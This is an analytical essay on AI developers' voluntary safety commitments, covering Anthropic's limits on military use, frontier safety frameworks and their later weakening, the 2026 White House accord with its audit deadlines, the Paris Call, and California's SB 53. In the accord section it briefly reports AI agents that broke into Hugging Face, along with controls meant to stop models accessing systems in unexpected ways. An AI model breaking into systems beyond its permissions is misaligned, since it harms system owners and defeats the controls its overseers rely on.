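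Critics of Anthropic have a serious argument about who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a government that misuses AI. This is a good reason for Congress to set the limits, and for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth tried to do.

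Anthropic kept its promise, but that may not have changed what the military can do. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar limits. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the work is secret.

### Promises to stop at a threshold

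Developers' main voluntary promises about dangerous capabilities are frontier safety frameworks, in which they set thresholds for those capabilities and say what they will do when a model reaches them. Jackson and colleagues trace the spread of these frameworks to the 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed commitments to add safeguards as risks grew, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

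Leading developers have since acted on the first part. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened security for the model's weights, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology although it lacked definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out a danger, which is close to the burden of proof that the Beijing scientists wanted.

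In April 2026 Anthropic went further by initially giving Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners for defensive security work. The company lost sales, but it could still sell the model to those partners and keep developing the next one.

Companies have been less willing to keep promises that might stop their work. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

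Anthropic made the most important retreat in February 2026, the month of its confrontation with Hegseth. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the new version, Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment and instead promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

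The argument has some force. If six developers each promise to pause at the same threshold, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all six pause is only about 53%. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because each developer that continues gives the others a reason to follow. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge offers little protection if it applies only when nobody else is racing.

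### Why the same company kept one promise and dropped another

Cost explains much of why companies restrict particular uses of AI more readily than they pause development. Anthropic risked losing many customers by refusing two military uses, but it could still sell Claude to everyone else and train new models. A long pause in development would have threatened the whole company. The 2020 moratoria fit the same pattern because they involved small parts of very large businesses.

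Competition undermines a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe more than one meant to avoid complicity. A company that refuses to take part in mass surveillance can avoid complicity even if a competitor takes the contract, but a company that pauses development to prevent a catastrophe achieves much less if a competitor builds the same model a few months later. This makes use bans better suited to voluntary adoption and is a strong argument for making capability limits compulsory.

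Publicity can push companies toward limits on AI or away from them. It helped bring about the 2020 moratoria and made it hard for Anthropic to abandon its two limits quietly. Anthropic told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and technology trade groups filed briefs supporting it. Dropping the pause commitment also drew criticism, but no customer left over Anthropic's plan to keep improving its models.

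### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They promised internal controls, independent audits and board review. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing these commitments.

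The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

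Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor learned nothing for a year. The deadlines also don't specify what counts as failing an audit or what a company must do if it fails.

One part of the accord comes close to a behaviour red line. The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This would cover agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But the companies promised to install controls, which is easier than promising that no model will get past them.

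It is unclear whether the accord will become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding, while Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

AI companies' earlier voluntary safety commitments to the White House had mixed results. Seven companies made commitments in July 2023 and eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. The second figure may understate how well companies protect their weights, since they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Still, a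 commitment that outsiders can't check is worth less to the public, even if the company is keeping it.

### The Paris Call

Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). These pledges are closer than the White House accord to what supporters of capability red lines want, because they concern what models can do. But the Call has nearly the opposite weakness to the accord, since it sets no deadlines and promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

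OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the American one, while Microsoft signed only the French one. Because companies can choose which agreements to sign, they can avoid the terms they like least. Neither agreement sets a capability level at which everyone must stop, so a company could keep every promise in both and still release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon.

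### Are flexible promises better than statutes?

Companies reply that voluntary promises can keep up with technology, while laws can't. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the White House accord as "a start". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that the AI principles and legislative proposals in a House task force's report, then less than two years old, had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic applied stronger biological safeguards to some models on the day they released them.

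Companies can add protections quickly, which is an advantage, but the changes to their frameworks show that they also use this flexibility to remove protections, often when keeping a promise would soon cost them money. A statute's slowness is useful then, because a company under pressure from a rival or a large customer can't quickly get it repealed.

Under California's SB 53, the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks but must then follow them. They may still weaken or drop a commitment if they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days, which is less risky than breaking the commitment secretly.

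A stronger version would let developers tighten their frameworks immediately but make them wait, perhaps for 90 days, before loosening them, while a regulator decides whether to object. Companies could still respond quickly to new dangers, but they could no longer lower a threshold just before releasing a model that crosses it. Some would probably promise less in the first place, and legislators would then have to set a minimum themselves.
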